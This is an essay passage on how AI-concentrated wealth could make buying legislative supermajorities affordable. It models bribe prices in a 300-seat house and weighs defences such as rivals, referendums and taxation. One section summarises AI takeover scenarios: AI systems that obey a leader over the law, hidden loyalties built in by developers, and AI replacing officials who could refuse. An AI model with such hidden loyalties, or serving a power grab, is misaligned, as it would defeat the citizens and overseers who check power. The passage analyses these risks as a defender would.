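A buyer facing one yes-or-no vote, with known prices and no rival, can use the simple ranking from earlier. The calculation becomes harder when the buyer wants particular results on several measures and each payment affects how a member votes on all of them. *The Complexity of Probabilistic Lobbying* (Binkele-Raible, Erdélyi and colleagues, 2011) studies this problem, assuming that a payment makes a favourable vote more likely but does not guarantee it. In its example, a payment of 100 raises one voter's chance of supporting an issue from 40 to 70 per cent.

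They find that some versions are quick to solve, while others are NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. An earlier version, in which the buyer can change the votes of a fixed number of people, is W[2]-complete, which means no known method is reliably fast even when that number is small. Trying every group of 10 in a house of 300 would mean checking more than a billion billion combinations. In *Coalition Tactics*, Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2026) find a similar mixture of easy and hard problems when someone bribes voters to help a coalition of parties win seats.

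An assessor shouldn't count this difficulty as a defence. The results describe the worst cases, a house has only a few hundred members, and a buyer willing to overpay by a few per cent doesn't need the cheapest set. AI may speed up the search, but the buyer's main difficulty is finding out the members' prices.

### Dependence on AI wealth

The argument over California's tax shows that dependence on wealthy taxpayers already affects politics. The state's budget relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents, and Governor Gavin Newsom opposed the measure partly because he thought it would drive them away. CBS News cites a Stanford study which found that billionaires who had already left had put about $540 billion, or 30 per cent of the state's billionaire wealth, beyond the tax. Acemoglu and fellow economist Joseph Stiglitz supported the tax and noted that venture funding in California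 had grown since the union proposed it. As in Delaware, some opponents may have acted from conviction and others from fear.

Data centres give a firm the most power before it builds them, because it can take a planned site elsewhere but can't move a finished one, just as the copper company couldn't move Montana's ore. Localities also have power, and 43 cities voted in 2026 to restrict data centres.

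Running public services on one firm's AI systems could create a stronger dependence than either. The firm could stop a service in a day, and a replacement might take a year if officials no longer knew how to do the work themselves. No one has reported a firm using such a position to influence an amendment.

### A house of 300 seats

Suppose an amendment needs two-thirds of all 300 members, which is 200 votes, and 160 will vote for it unpaid. The cheapest of the 140 opponents has a reserve price of $50,000, and the price rises by $50,000 with each further opponent, up to $7 million. The buyer needs 40 of them, and the fortieth costs $2 million, about three times the price alleged in Nigeria, adjusted for inflation.

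The next table changes one thing at a time and assumes that no rival bids.

| Assumption | Price of 200 votes | Evidence for the change |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer can't tell members apart and offers everyone $2 million | $400 million | Starting point |
| The buyer knows every reserve price | $41 million | Conjecture: nobody has tested this on legislators |
| Persuasion also lowers every price by a fifth | $33 million | Experiments on volunteers, not legislators |
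| The buyer knows every price, and losing the firm's services would cost each opponent $1 million | $10.5 million | Conjecture for AI, though firms have used similar pressure |
| The same, but the loss is $2 million | Nothing | Conjecture |

The second table adds a rival and uses the two sums from California as the most the rival would spend. The lower figure in each range assumes that the rival can't sway any of the 160 supporters, and the higher figure assumes that any of them would switch for a small sum.

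| Most the rival would spend | Price at two-thirds | Price at three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $41 million | $107 million |
| $33.5 million | $187 million to $358 million | $318 million to $494 million |
| $378 million | $869 million to $1.6 billion | $1.2 billion to $2 billion |

Adding a rival with $33.5 million under a two-thirds rule raises the price more than moving to a three-quarters rule with no rival. But a buyer with $260 billion could pay the highest price in the table with less than 1 per cent of that fortune, so neither the threshold nor a rival of ordinary wealth would make the votes unaffordable.

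A rival still helps by forcing the buyer to approach more people. With no rival, the buyer pays 40 members. If each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting the offer, the risk of exposure is 55 per cent. Against a rival with $33.5 million and wavering supporters, the buyer's cheapest plan is to pay 240 members, which makes exposure almost certain. That gives a very rich buyer another reason to prefer lawful benefits, which the buyer need not hide.

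### Would anyone be left to resist?

Some writers expect AI to concentrate power so far that the price of votes would hardly matter. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that anyone seizing power has always needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse, and that advanced AI could do their work instead. They worry about AI systems that obey a leader instead of the law, hidden loyalties that developers build into systems other people use, and a few people having sole access to the most powerful capabilities. In one route they describe, someone already in office gradually removes the checks on their power, and a constitutional amendment could be part of that.

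If they are right, the weakness is in the people the rule depends on. A supermajority requirement needs clerks who count honestly, investigators who follow payments and police who enforce a court's decision. In 2026 Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after strong protests from OpenAI employees. A company whose AI did most of the work would have fewer employees who could protest.

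In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, consumers and taxpayers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, and wealth from AI can shape the laws meant to control it, even if nobody plans this. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI firms would have reason to listen to them more than to voters. Every country might then depend on a few firms as Delaware depends on its corporations.

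Both arguments are conjectures about systems more capable than today's. One reply is that other rich firms may resist whoever takes the lead, as they did over regulation in 2026. That check works only while the firms' interests differ, and the California donors show how readily rich people can cooperate against a tax on all of them.

Public hostility is another check, but it probably protects a constitution only when voters can see who is paying. By election day, two-thirds of American voters thought AI would do more harm than good, according to an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies. Californians nevertheless sided with the billionaires against the tax. Opposition from the governor, the teachers' association and the medical association may explain part of that result, but the organisers had also taken care to put emergency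 workers in the advertisements and keep the donors out of view.

AI could also make payments easier to detect by comparing members' asset declarations with company records and court files, though no case in the earlier sections tests this. It would help only if the people using it were independent of the buyer, and in 2025 Ukraine's parliament voted to take that independence away from its anti-corruption investigators.

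Finally, governments can tax and regulate a firm before its lead becomes decisive. This may be the strongest defence because it reduces the buyer's wealth instead of trying to withstand it, but a buyer can respond with an amendment like Proposition 42. The billionaires' counter-measures also made the union spend most of its available money on gathering signatures early in the year, leaving little for the campaign. A drafter could require any amendment that limits the power to tax or regulate to win two referendums a year apart, with equal public funding for both sides in each campaign. Opponents would then have time and money to respond, whatever the buyer spent on the first vote.
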